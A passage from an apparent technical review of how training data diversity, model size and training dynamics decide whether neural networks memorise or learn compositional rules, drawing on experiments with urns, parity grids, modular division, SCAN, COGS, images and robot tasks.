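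Their networks partly matched this account. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The measured complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the number where temporary generalisation began. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, while the theory predicts that it should keep rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have fully learned the memorising solution. They do not explain why networks above the threshold never switch, and they point out that the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas networks learn by gradient descent.

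Whether the solution that generalises better is also the simpler one depends on how complexity is measured. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that in some layers of language models, more complex internal activity was associated with better generalisation.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explained the urn task without assuming a simplicity bias or fitting any parameters. They asked how much data a learner needs to estimate each solution. A learner that memorises has to estimate the proportions in every urn. With D urns and k types of ball, that makes D(k − 1) separate numbers. After n training balls, even an ideal learner's average loss exceeds that of the perfect memorising predictor by about

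D(k − 1) / (2n)

With 512 urns, 32 types and 128,000 balls, the excess is about 0.06 nats per ball, and doubling the number of urns doubles it. The general solution only turns counts into probabilities, which takes about k² numbers however many urns there are. The model can therefore learn it early, and greater diversity delays only the memorising solution.

Trained Transformers followed the theory closely. When the researchers plotted loss against the number of training balls per urn parameter, the curves for different diversities, numbers of types and sequence lengths fell on nearly the same line. This is probably the clearest support for the idea that diversity makes memorising harder without affecting the general solution. It also suggests that models favour the general solution early in training because it requires less data to learn.

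In this theory, the data needed to memorise grows only in proportion to the number of urns, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grew faster than that. The two can grow at different rates because a network that learns less from each step as training goes on would need more than twice as many steps to extract twice as much information.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) argues that training a network to predict each item from the earlier ones favours simple models, because the total loss is low only if the network infers a good model from few examples. This total loss equals the network's prequential code length, the measure that Kharitonov and Chaabouni used. In the paper's experiments, networks trained to predict new items did better on new tasks than networks trained to reproduce items already in the prompt, but only when prompts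 were short.

That helps explain why a network infers a simple model from its prompt, but not why training would produce the generalising predictor for urns, since the memorising predictor gives a shorter code for the training urns. The total favours the generalising predictor only if it also includes the length of the predictor itself, which for the memorising one includes its table of urns. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not measure this length, and rely on a varied set of training tasks to stop the network from memorising.

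### Do these results apply to compositional rules?

These experiments apply only partly to compositional solutions, because the general solutions in them don't combine parts. Ridge regression estimates a list of numbers, and the urn predictor counts balls. A new urn is another draw from the same distribution as the training urns, whereas "jump twice" is a new combination of a known word and a known operation. The general predictor for urns also doesn't need to store anything more when training includes another urn, but a compositional rule needs a new dictionary entry for every new verb.

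Memorising also means something different here. The memorising predictor stores tasks rather than links from each input to its output, so it can handle a new sequence of balls from a familiar urn. A network that uses surface memorisation on SCAN could not do the equivalent.

The formula is misleading if applied directly to SCAN. When the lookup table and the rule both fit the training data perfectly, ΔL is zero, so training should choose the simpler rule however long it lasts. Yet Lake and Baroni's networks failed on "jump". The formula compares only two solutions, so it leaves out partial rules such as the one for "jump".

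### Smaller starting weights favour the rule

*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* tested the preference for simple solutions on a task that does combine parts. The input contains a number from 20 to 100 followed by two symbols, each meaning "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" or "subtract 8". The network has to apply both operations in order. Training covered 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols and left out the two that combine "subtract 2" with "subtract 8". No other pair adds up to −10, so the network couldn't get these cases right by reusing another pair's answer.

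The researchers varied the size of the random weights at the start of training. They set the typical weight to 1/d^r, where d is the number of inputs to a layer and r controls the scale. With 100 inputs, for instance, raising r from 0.5 to 1 cuts the typical weight from 0.1 to 0.01. Keeping weight decay fixed, they found three outcomes:

- With large starting weights, the network mostly memorised and did poorly on all new inputs.
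- With medium ones, it learned each pair of symbols as a unit. It handled new numbers with familiar pairs but failed on the missing pairs.
- With small ones, it learned the four operations separately and handled the missing pairs as well.

In the medium case, the network again learned only a partial rule, but it would have passed an ordinary held-out test. The tasks and their diversity were the same in all three cases, so the number of patterns can't by itself determine which solution a network learns. The researchers think small starting weights help because they lead many units to respond to the same few features, which makes the network behave like a smaller one. The test of new combinations was narrow, since the two missing pairs are the same two operations in opposite orders.

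## What if the model can memorise before it finds the rule?

A network can memorise even when the rule is the more efficient solution. Training changes the weights in whatever way lowers the current loss, so the network may fit the training data by memorising before it has learned the rule. Little error then remains to drive further learning, and without weight decay the network may never find the rule.

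A model memorises first if its memorisation time, the number of training steps before it reproduces its training data, is shorter than its rule-learning time, the number of steps before it follows the rule. More training examples reliably lengthen the memorisation time. They usually affect the rule-learning time much less, though there are exceptions.

### How memorising can stop the rule from forming

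*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) analyses the competition between memorising and finding the rule in a small Transformer. The training data consisted of K items, each randomly labelled +1 or −1. Each input showed 100 labelled items, then repeated one without its label, and the network had to supply the label. It could memorise all K labels, or it could find the matching item in the input and copy its label. Only copying works for items that never appeared in training.

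In their simplified model, one part of the network memorises, another part copies, and the network adds their outputs. The copying part learns at a speed proportional to the probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. This probability starts at 50%. When it has fallen to 5%, the copying part learns at a tenth of its initial speed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copying part needs 1,000 steps at full speed, and that memorising slows it down exponentially:

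- If its speed falls to 37% of its previous value every 10,000 steps, the copying part is ready after about 1,050 steps.
- If the same fall takes 1,200 steps, it is ready after about 2,150.
- If the fall takes 800 steps, all its future progress adds up to only 800 full-speed steps, so it never forms.

A small change in how fast the network memorises can therefore determine whether it learns the general solution. In the full Transformer, the switch from memorising to copying came at about 10,000 items. Near that point, runs that differed only in their random seed mostly either learned to copy fairly early or never learned to copy.

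Memorisation time grew roughly as K to the power 0.7, so doubling K, the number of items, lengthened it by about 60%. The memorising part could handle 50,000 items when Nguyen and Reddy trained it separately, so lack of capacity did not cause the switch. Their theory also predicted that the switch point would grow as the number of items per input to the power 1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41. These networks had almost no weight decay. With more weight decay, training can continue to change a network that already fits its data, as happens in grokking.

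### Patterns with an even number of black squares

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) measured both times in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training images and can then turn pure noise into new images. Each image was a grid of 36 black or white squares, divided into groups of G squares. Every group had to contain an even number of black squares, a rule known as even parity. With G = 3, a group can have zero or two black squares, which gives four valid patterns.

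Parity is hard to learn gradually because any G − 1 squares in a group determine the remaining one, but fewer than G − 1 give no information about it.

The main model had about 16.5 million weights and trained for a million steps, with 256 images per step and no weight decay. The researchers regularly generated 2,048 images to check its progress. They defined the rule-learning time as the first step where over 90% of the images in every group obeyed the rule, and the memorisation time as the first step where over 10% of the images were exact copies of training images.

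With 4,096 training images, the rule-learning time depended strongly on G:

| Squares per group (G) | Rule-learning time (steps) |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 10,000 |
| 4 | about 100,000 |
| 6 | around 100,000 in the runs that succeeded |
| 9 or more | not learned within 1 million |

The time rises roughly tenfold each time G increases by one, from G = 2 to G = 4. This trend does not extend to G = 6, where it would predict ten million steps, far more than the successful runs took.

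Memorisation time hardly depended on G. It was about the same whether or not the model had learned the rule, but grew with the number of training images N:

memorisation time ≈ 35 × N^1.14

Doubling the number of images therefore makes memorising take about 2.2 times as long. The time needed to learn the rule barely changed with the number of images. Between 1,024 and 65,536 images, the learning curves were indistinguishable for G = 2 and G = 3, and shifted only slightly later with more images for G = 4 and G = 6.

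At G = 6, the model memorised first and never learned the rule when trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images, but it could learn the rule with 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. By the formula, memorising takes about 95,000 steps with 1,024 images, 208,000 with 2,048 and 460,000 with 4,096. The larger sets gave the model enough time to find the rule before it started memorising.

This supports part of Zhou and colleagues' argument without relying on circuit efficiency, because the outcome depended on how many steps each solution took. The training loss in these runs didn't penalise large weights, so smaller weights can't be why the model ended up with the rule. In a separate test with G = 6, adding weight decay had little effect on how long either solution took over most of the range, although a strong setting kept the model from learning the rule.

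The model's success was often temporary, as in the in-context learning experiments. Wang and colleagues use the term "innovation window" for the period when the model produces images that are both valid and new. Before the model began copying whole images, its new images were already becoming more similar to the training set.

The length of this window also depends on the type of model. It was shorter when the researchers trained GPT-style Transformers to produce the same patterns one square at a time, and both times were much shorter. For 4,096 images, their formula for memorisation time gives about 6,700 steps, compared with 460,000 for the diffusion model.

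### What did the image generators learn?

New images mostly recombined groups from the training data. For G up to 12, nearly all valid groups in the generated images were copies of training groups.

This result is hard to avoid with so few possible groups. With G = 6 there are only 32 valid groups, and 4,096 training images contain 24,576 groups, so every valid group almost certainly appears many times. A model that had learned parity would produce only familiar groups, and so would a model that had stored the 32 valid groups and combined them in new ways.

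The images show compositional generalisation if each group counts as a part, since the model combines familiar groups in new ways. But they don't show that it learned the parity rule inside each group. Leaving some valid groups out of training would be a better test of that.

Larger groups come closer to such a test. With G = 18, there are 131,072 valid groups, and 4,096 images can contain at most 8,192 of them. At this size, the model produced no more valid new groups than expected by chance.

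### A short rule can be hard to learn

Delaying memorisation is not always enough for the model to learn the rule. With 65,536 images, the formula predicts a memorisation time of about 11 million steps, far beyond the end of training. Yet only one of three runs learned the rule for G = 6, compared with two of three for 4,096 images. Three runs are too few to compare the success rates, but the failures with 65,536 images can't be due to the model memorising first. Even the largest model, with about 130 million weights, failed to learn the rule for G = 9 or more.

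The length of a rule doesn't explain these failures, because it is a poor guide to how long the model takes to learn the rule. "Every group has an even number of black squares" is equally short for groups of three and groups of nine, but the model learned it for groups of three in about 10,000 steps and didn't learn it for groups of nine in a million.

A rule that involves many squares can also be easy to learn. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on images in which exactly K of the 36 squares had one of the two colours. It learned this rule as quickly as parity with G = 2, and the value of K made little difference. They suggest that counting is easier because each square adds separately to the total. Parity depends on the product of all the values in a group, so changing any one square reverses the answer.

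Rules made of several easy constraints fell in between. The model needed only about 1,000 steps to learn 6 × 6 grids in which each row contains six different symbols. Latin squares, which also require different symbols in each column, and a small version of Sudoku took longer. The model learned the rows much earlier than the columns. Memorisation time was similar across most of these rules.

A compositional rule therefore needs to be easy to find as well as short. The number of steps a model needs to learn SCAN's rules can't be worked out from the size of the grammar, so it would have to be measured.

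### Why larger models memorise first

Song and Ye compared the two times across models of different sizes. Their task was division modulo a prime number p, where a/b is the number that, when multiplied by b, leaves the same remainder as a after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. They trained two-layer Transformers on half of all possible pairs, using ten random seeds for each model size.

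They measured rule-learning time as the number of epochs a model needed to reach 99% accuracy on the other half of the pairs. Because a model can fit the training pairs by using the rule as well as by memorising, they measured memorisation time with separate models trained on random inputs with random answers. They matched the amount of information in this data to the real task and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%.

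Small models often generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise it. With p = 107, the training answers amount to about 38,000 bits, and the researchers estimate that a model with about 137,000 weights could store about 107,000 bits. In at least one of its ten runs, that model got new pairs right as soon as it fitted the training pairs.

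The likely reason is that memorising is slow when it would use up much of a model's capacity. The memorisation times roughly followed

memorisation time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

where f is the share of the model's estimated capacity that the data would fill. Each row below doubles the size of the model:

| Share of capacity filled (f) | Memorisation time (epochs) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3,100 |
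| 0.25 | about 190 |
| 0.125 | about 50 |

The time to learn the rule only roughly halved with each doubling, so memorising gained more from extra size and eventually became faster. Larger models then fitted the training pairs first and generalised later. They still generalised, probably because Song and Ye used strong weight decay. Memorising first delayed learning the rule in their experiments, but could prevent it in the parity experiments.

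This may also explain why Zhou and colleagues' six-layer network needed more added verbs than their three-layer one. In the parity experiments, though, larger models both memorised and learned the rule sooner, so greater size didn't necessarily narrow the window. The smallest diffusion model had barely begun to memorise after a million steps, but it was also slower to learn the rule.

The model size at which the two times crossed was a good predictor of the size at which delayed generalisation began, but it was biased upwards. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the prediction was typically about 48% too high. One possible reason is that the random data took longer to memorise than the real answers would have, which would move the crossing point to a larger model size.

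### A prediction for larger primes

Song and Ye used their fitted curves to predict that delayed generalisation would disappear once the task was large enough. In these curves, memorisation time levels off at a few epochs in very large models, while rule-learning time keeps falling. The curves therefore cross twice, and memorisation should come first only for model sizes between the crossings. Raising p adds pairs to memorise, which brings the crossings closer together. They should meet at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). Above that value, no model size should show a delay in every run.

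The researchers fitted the curves to primes from 97 to 139, then tested the prediction on larger primes. The range of model sizes with a consistent delay did shrink. But above p = 168, five combinations of prime and model size still showed a delay in all ten runs. These were at p = 173, 181 and 191. The researchers found no such combinations at 193, 197 or 199.

The general pattern was right, and all the exceptions fell within the 95% interval. But the test is less strict than it may seem, because a single run without a delay is enough to rule out a consistent delay. At p = 199, 30 of the 190 runs still showed delayed generalisation. The researchers also tested only some model sizes, so they could have missed a narrow range of sizes where the delay remained consistent.

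### More examples can also slow down the rule

In the experiments so far, adding examples delayed memorising and left the rule-learning time almost unchanged. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* reports a case where adding examples also delayed learning the rule. In the main task, small Transformers received two five-letter strings and had to produce a 6 × 6 table of scores for aligning them, as biologists align DNA sequences. A short rule calculates each inner entry from three of its neighbours.

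The Transformers learned to complete new tables in the fewest updates when the training set was of intermediate size. With too few examples they didn't generalise, and with many more they needed more updates. For three-digit multiplication, the number of updates instead fell as the data grew and then levelled off.

The researchers also added four random bits to each answer in the table task. No rule could predict these bits, so the model had to memorise them for each example. Memorising them took longer as the training set grew, which supports the view that memorising gets slower with more data. But the model also learned the rule more slowly, so a larger training set can favour the rule and still require more training.

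To find out why, the researchers used cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. In one of these, Rule 90, a new cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. If all starting rows are equally likely, knowing only the left neighbour doesn't help predict the new cell. In a small sample, however, the new cell may match its left neighbour more than half the time by chance. The match rate typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points with 100 independent cases and 0.5 points with 10,000.

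These accidental clues could help training get started. To test this, the researchers trained Transformers on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20, which makes single neighbours informative. With larger training sets, the Transformers then needed far fewer updates to handle ordinary rows. The researchers also compared two sets of 2,000 examples with the same outputs, and the Transformers took longer on average to fit the set that gave no single-neighbour clues in the first update. That comparison measured only how quickly they fitted the training data, and removing the clues also changed other properties of the starting rows.

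The cellular automata also show that short rules can be hard to learn. In Rule 150, a new cell is 1 if an odd number of three old cells were 1. Knowing any two of those old cells gives no information about the new one, and the Transformers rarely generalised within their training budget. Rule 110 is less regular, but single cells give some information about the new cell, and the Transformers learned it quickly.

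Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found a similar advantage for small training sets but explain it differently. In one task, a network had to compute the parity of six particular bits out of 20. It needed about 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and over 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step used every training example once, so training on the smaller set took roughly 100 times less computation.

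The advantage remained when Liu and colleagues removed the single-bit clues from the small set. Training on a small set with random labels gave a comparable speed-up, although those labels contain no information about the rule. They argue that chance imbalances in a small sample make some layers grow faster than others, which helps the network learn useful features. Consistent with this, adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers greatly reduced the advantage.

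Accidental clues may still matter for Rule 90, but they can't be the general explanation. Both papers suggest that how long a model takes to learn the rule can depend on the particular sample as well as the rule. This may also be relevant to Charton and Kempe's multiplication networks, which did better with repeated examples than with fresh ones.

### What happens when the variety itself changes?

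Most of these experiments do not test pattern diversity directly. Wang and colleagues varied the number of images, the difficulty of the rule and the size of the model. Song and Ye varied the size of the model and the prime. A larger prime adds new numbers to the task, but it also adds many more pairs.

Their fitted formulas still give a rough idea of how adding symbols to a task affects training. Going from p = 97 to p = 139 adds 42 numbers and roughly doubles the number of training pairs. If the smaller set would fill a fifth of a model's capacity, memorising the larger set would take that model about 15 times as many epochs. Learning the rule would take about 15% fewer epochs, although each epoch would be twice as long. In this case, the added symbols and pairs delay memorising far more than they delay learning the rule.

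Gibson and colleagues tested variety more directly by changing the number of Markov chains. With more chains, the model took longer to memorise, but the time it needed to form the general solution stayed about the same. At about 94 chains, the lower of their two thresholds, the model began to generalise before it memorised.

They then changed the speed of each mechanism separately. Slowing down only the general mechanism roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the switch. Speeding up memorisation, by showing the model which chain each sequence came from, raised that number about tenfold. The first change is especially informative because it altered only the training updates, not the data or the network's design. This is good evidence that the order in which solutions form can determine which one a model learns, at least on this task.

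If the same holds for compositional tasks, more varied patterns should help when they delay memorising more than they delay learning the rule. New verbs in familiar sentence patterns probably do this, because they add examples without making "twice" or "left" harder to learn. New patterns that require more parts to interact could have the opposite effect, like raising G in the parity task. Zhou and colleagues' very long SCAN* commands, which made a new verb harder to learn, may be an example of this.

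If a network finds the partial rule for "jump" early, training does little to push it towards the full rule, and delaying memorisation would not help. Extra verbs would help only if they made the full rule easier to find than the partial one.

Patel and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens. If memorisation time depends mainly on the number of examples, as it did for the image generators, adding verbs to a training set of fixed size should have had little effect on it. Yet accuracy on "jump" rose sharply. Either variety delays memorisation even when the number of examples stays the same, or it helps the network find the full rule. Measuring how long the network takes to memorise and to find the full rule on SCAN, with different numbers of verbs and a fixed number of examples, would help to separate these explanations.

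## Which kinds of diversity help?

Variety seems to help most when it adds items of the same type as the one a network has to handle in a new way. Unrelated variety does little, and more examples of familiar kinds may do nothing. The amount a network must memorise doesn't predict this pattern, since almost any new example adds to it. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch on artificial sentences and images.

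### New kinds of noun phrase

Moisio and colleagues define type diversity as the number of different ways the training data builds a phrase of a given grammatical type. "A cat" and "the mice" follow one pattern for noun phrases, and "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" follow another, so data with all four has a type diversity of two for noun phrases. Adding "a dog on a rug" doesn't change this number because it repeats the second pattern. Each verb counts as its own way of building a verb, so adding "swim" to SCAN raises the type diversity of verbs by one.

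They used this idea to question whether new structures are inherently harder for Transformers than new words, as earlier researchers had concluded from COGS. COGS has at least 20 words of each type but only three kinds of noun phrase: common nouns ("a cat"), proper nouns ("Alice") and phrases with a preposition ("a cat on a mat"). Phrases with a preposition appear as subjects only in the test.

In an earlier experiment, Wu and others (2023) added participial phrases, such as "a man painting the spaceship", to the training data, and accuracy on the test rose from 0% to 24.7%. They thought the phrases helped by changing the word order and the numbering of the variables, because no training sentence had previously begun with a long noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 32.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. When they then kept the participial phrases in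 subjects but removed them from objects, accuracy fell to 0.2%. If word order were the explanation, removing them from objects should have made no difference, since the test is about subjects.

In another version, participial phrases had the same label in the logical form as prepositional phrases. "Painting" then behaved like another preposition, so the training data in effect contained the test structure. Accuracy was 81.8% with participial phrases in subjects only and 83.8% with them in both positions, so direct examples of the structure in subject position were enough by themselves. Learning that two different kinds of phrase are interchangeable seems to require seeing at least one of them in both positions.

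Moisio and colleagues then added more kinds of noun phrase one after another, with 12 training runs at each step:

| Training data | Accuracy on the new subjects (%) |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 2.1 |
| Original kinds, with 60% more sentences | 1.7 |
| Participial phrases as subjects | 6.2 |
| Participial phrases as objects too | 16.8 |
| Adjectives added | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses added ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 |
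| Plurals added | 69.3 |
| Seven more verb tenses added | 73.3 |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase added | 92.4 |

From the third row on, each row includes the additions above it. The scores differ from those in the first experiment partly because the logical forms used a new format.

The additions made the training set longer, so the second row controls for length. It has as much text as the most varied set, but the extra sentences only put other words into the old structures, and accuracy did not improve. The tenses are a second check because they add variety to verbs rather than noun phrases. They raised the average by 4 points, less than one standard error. The average still had room to rise, since the invented phrases then added 19 points.

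The table can't show which kind of noun phrase helps most, because the researchers added the kinds in a fixed order. Relative clauses may have helped so much partly because they follow the noun, as prepositional phrases do.

### A hundred and twenty versions of SCAN

SCAN allowed a more controlled test. Moisio and colleagues built 120 training sets of roughly equal size that varied three types independently:

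- Verbs, with "jump" as the test case and up to 90 invented verbs added.
- Verb phrases, with "opposite" as the test case and up to 90 invented patterns added. One of these, "avaa", turns "walk avaa left" into LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.
- Patterns that repeat or reorder three verb phrases, with one reordering as the test case and up to 16 others added.

In training, each test item appeared only on its own or in a single simple example. For each of the three types of diversity, accuracy rose from about 0–3% when the training data had little of it to 60–90% when the data had the most. New structures were about as easy as new words when the data contained similar numbers of each, so the gap between them in COGS is probably because COGS has few structures.

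The other types of diversity had smaller effects, helping somewhat when the network had too little of the relevant kind but otherwise lowering accuracy. Adding 90 verb-phrase patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when the training set had 10 added verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when it had 90. The drop probably occurred because the training sets stayed the same size, so each added pattern left fewer examples for everything else.

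Even when variety is of the right type, its benefit may depend on how similar the new items are to the test item. Accuracy on "opposite" stopped improving after about 60 added patterns. "Opposite" produces three output symbols, and the set with 30 added patterns already included all five other possible three-symbol patterns. Every pattern added beyond those 30 produced a longer output.

Results on natural language are less clear-cut. On SLOG, an extension of COGS with more structural tests, a series of changes raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Most of the gain came from noun-phrase diversity, but changes to the format of the logical forms also contributed. Accuracy on one kind of nested phrase rose from near zero to about 80%, while accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Type diversity is therefore important, but it isn't enough for some structures.

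### Is it cost or evidence?

These results suggest a competing explanation to the cost argument, which is that new items help because they show that different things belong to one category and behave alike. This report calls it the category-evidence explanation. For example, a learner that has seen several kinds of noun phrase as both subjects and objects has good reason to expect that anything that can be an object can also be a subject.

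The two explanations make different predictions about several of the changes:

| Change to the training data | More to memorise? | More evidence of a shared category? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% more sentences of old kinds | Yes | No | No gain |
| Participial phrases in subjects only | Yes | No | Little or no gain |
| Participial phrases in both positions | Yes | Yes | 0% to 32% |
| More verb tenses | Yes | No | No clear gain |
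| Copies of the whole vocabulary | Yes | No | 19.9% to 95.5% on Around Right |

Category evidence predicts the first four results, and the cost of storing whole examples predicts only the third and fifth.

The bit-counting argument works better if we suppose that a network learns separate lists of noun-phrase rules for subjects and objects instead of storing whole sentences. At the 60 bits per rule used in the earlier worked example, the original data needs two rules for subjects and three for objects, or 300 bits. One shared list of three rules takes 180 bits, a saving of 120. If participial phrases appear in both positions, separate lists take 420 bits and a shared list takes 240, so the saving grows to 180. If they appear only in subjects, separate lists take 360 bits and a shared list still takes 240, so the saving stays at 120. A new kind of phrase therefore increases the saving from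 sharing only if it appears in both positions, which matches the experiment.

But this version has the same weakness as the simple description-length argument had with "jump". A network could use one shared list and add an exception that phrases with a preposition can't be subjects. This partial rule takes only a few more bits to describe than the full one, however many kinds of phrase the data contains. Description length may therefore explain why the network forms a shared category, but not why it leaves out the exception.

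Evidence can explain that, but a simple calculation shows a problem here too. One standard estimate of the chance that the next item will fit a pattern is (cases that fit + 1) / (cases seen + 2). In the original data, both other kinds of noun phrase appear in both positions, which gives 3/4, or 75%. Adding participial phrases in both positions raises this to 80%, while adding them in subjects only lowers it to 60%, because just two of the three kinds then fit. These estimates are in the right order, but all are above 50%, so a learner that chose the most probable answer would have passed the test in every case. The networks scored almost nothing on the original data, so they either needed far more evidence than this or treated the absence of such subjects in training as strong evidence against them.

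Jabbar and others (2025) argued that the test isn't well posed with the original data, because nothing in training shows that a phrase with a preposition can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues reply that people regularly understand structures they have never seen used as subjects. Both sides could accept that the original data leaves the question open and that training on more kinds of noun phrase gives the intended answer more support.

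Vocabulary copying is the hardest case for the category-evidence explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that AugZero worked on Around Right even though every copy also lacks its version of "around right". In the original data, the only other direction, "left", appears after "around". With 200 copies, all 200 versions of "left" appear after their version of "around", but none of the other 199 versions of "right" do. By the same estimate, the chance that "around right" is a valid phrase falls from 67% to 50%.

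So something besides category evidence seems to have pushed the networks towards the rule on this split. The cost explanation is also incomplete, because it gives a reason to learn what the 200 copies have in common, and that includes the absence of the missing phrase. It is still unclear why the networks filled that gap correctly.

### More colours, or more pictures?

Experiments on images test more directly whether variety works by straining a network's capacity. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on computer-generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders. The network received a picture and had to fill in missing words in a description of it, such as the shape of a small red object. Cubes and cylinders each appeared in only some colours during training, and the test showed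 each shape in the colours it had lacked.

With eight colours, the network was almost perfect on familiar combinations but got the shape wrong nearly every time on new ones. Guessing would have scored 33%, so the network had apparently learned to infer shape from colour. Using more pictures with the same eight colours slightly lowered its accuracy on new combinations. Raising the number of colours to 216 increased this accuracy by up to 89 percentage points, and even a quarter of the 216-colour pictures worked much better than the full eight-colour set.

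del Río and colleagues first suspected that so many colours left the network without enough capacity to learn every combination of colour and shape. If so, a smaller network should generalise better on eight colours, and a larger one should generalise worse on 216. They found the opposite in both cases. This is good evidence against a simple shortage of space. It is weaker evidence against other versions of the cost argument, since memorising might still require larger weights or more training time. Shrinking a network may also make the general solution harder to learn.

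They then looked at how strongly colour and shape were linked in the training data, using mutual information. This measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose there are only cubes and cylinders, equally common, and all colours are equally common. If a share s of the colours appears equally often on both shapes and every other colour belongs to one shape, then

mutual information = 1 − s bits

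When the shapes share no colours, colour identifies the shape completely (1 bit of information). When half of the colours are shared, colour gives 0.5 bits about the shape on average, whether there are eight colours or 216. The researchers could therefore vary how strongly colour predicts shape without changing the number of colours.

Networks were more accurate on new combinations when colour and shape were more weakly linked. The correlation between accuracy and the strength of this link, measured by a normalised version of mutual information, was −0.79. This supports the idea that networks need evidence that colour and shape vary independently. But more colours still helped when the strength of the link was about the same, so some of the benefit of variety came from something else, possibly the larger number of combinations to learn.

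Less variety can also help if it weakens a misleading clue. Limiting each picture to at most three colours raised accuracy on the shapes of new combinations by up to 14.8 points, but lowered accuracy on colours by up to 14.3. Randomly shifting all the hues in a picture raised shape accuracy by up to 15 points. Both changes make colour a less reliable guide to shape without adding new shapes.

### How many combinations does training need?

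Coverage is the share of possible parts, or combinations of parts, that appears in training. A training set can contain every part but only a small share of the combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the coverage of combinations by giving two attributes, such as colour and shape, n possible values each and showing each value in only k combinations. With ten colours, ten shapes and k = 2, training covers 20 of the 100 combinations.

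With n = 3 and k = 1, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained from scratch on four times as many images was still 60–80 points less accurate on new combinations than on familiar ones. When k = 1, each colour always comes with the same shape, so a network could identify shapes by colour alone and make no errors in training, however many images of the same combinations were added.

Accuracy improved with more combinations per value. It also improved when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values, leaving out one combination for each and keeping the number of images fixed. However, this design also raises the share of combinations seen in training, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more values from the effect of higher coverage.

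The networks' internal vectors changed as coverage increased:

| Combinations seen in training | Internal vectors | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Attributes hard to identify | About chance |
| 25–75% | Attributes identifiable but not cleanly separated | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Close to a sum of one vector per attribute | Over 90% on most data sets |

These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose the best version of each network.

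The additive structure in the last row explains how a network could handle a combination it has never seen. If the vector for a red square is red + square, then

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

Uselis and colleagues proved that with vectors like this, a simple classifier trained on two combinations per value will get every new combination right, if the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. The training combinations also have to link all the values. If two colours appeared only with two shapes, and two other colours only with two other shapes, the data would not determine how to combine values across the two groups.

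The proof assumes that the network already has additive vectors. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch developed them only when their training data included most of the combinations. A network may therefore need many examples to learn the additive structure, even though it needs few to use it afterwards.

### Pairs of subtasks for a robot

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that careful selection can greatly reduce the number of combinations needed. They trained a robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. This gives 64 tasks but only 48 pairs of choices: 16 object–container, 16 object–button and 16 container–button.

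Sixteen tasks can cover all 48 pairs exactly once. One way to choose them is to number the options from 0 to 3, take every object–container pair, and set the button to the remainder after adding the object and container numbers and dividing by 4. Training on such a set gave 78.2% success on the 48 unseen tasks, compared with 78.6% across all 64 tasks after training on all of them.

The researchers kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, so that number can't explain why more varied sets worked better. In one comparison, success on unseen tasks rose from 0.8% with 4 training tasks to 24% with 8 and 82% with 16, while the training loss on familiar tasks hardly changed. For a given number of training tasks, the robot also did better on unseen tasks when more of those tasks' pairs had appeared in training.

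When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set gave better results than all 64 tasks. Spreading a small number of demonstrations over 64 tasks leaves few for each, and the extra tasks contain no new pairs. The difference shrank as the total number of demonstrations grew.

The smallest training set paired the first object with the first container and button, the second with the second, and so on. It contained every object, container and button, but only 12 of the 48 possible pairs. The robot succeeded on 0.4% of other tasks. As in the image experiments with one combination per value, nothing in the data showed which part of the instruction should control which action.

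One more demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised success on the previously unseen ones to 54.7%. This isn't a test of compositional generalisation, because the robot had now seen those tasks. But training from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations worked much worse. The robot had probably already learned how to carry out each subtask and mainly lacked the link between instructions and actions.

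Covering pairs won't always be enough, since some tasks may depend on three or more choices at once. The pairs that matter also vary by task. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named a container only for the second object, so the correct first move depended on the second object's container. With 12 training tasks in every condition, covering more pairs of first object and second container raised success on unseen tasks and reduced attempts to put both objects in the same container.

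### Good coverage with no generalisation

High coverage can also fail completely. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply several functions in a row to a string of letters. In one version, each of six functions was a random table that replaced every letter with another. They trained the models on 80% of the possible function sequences and tested them on the rest.

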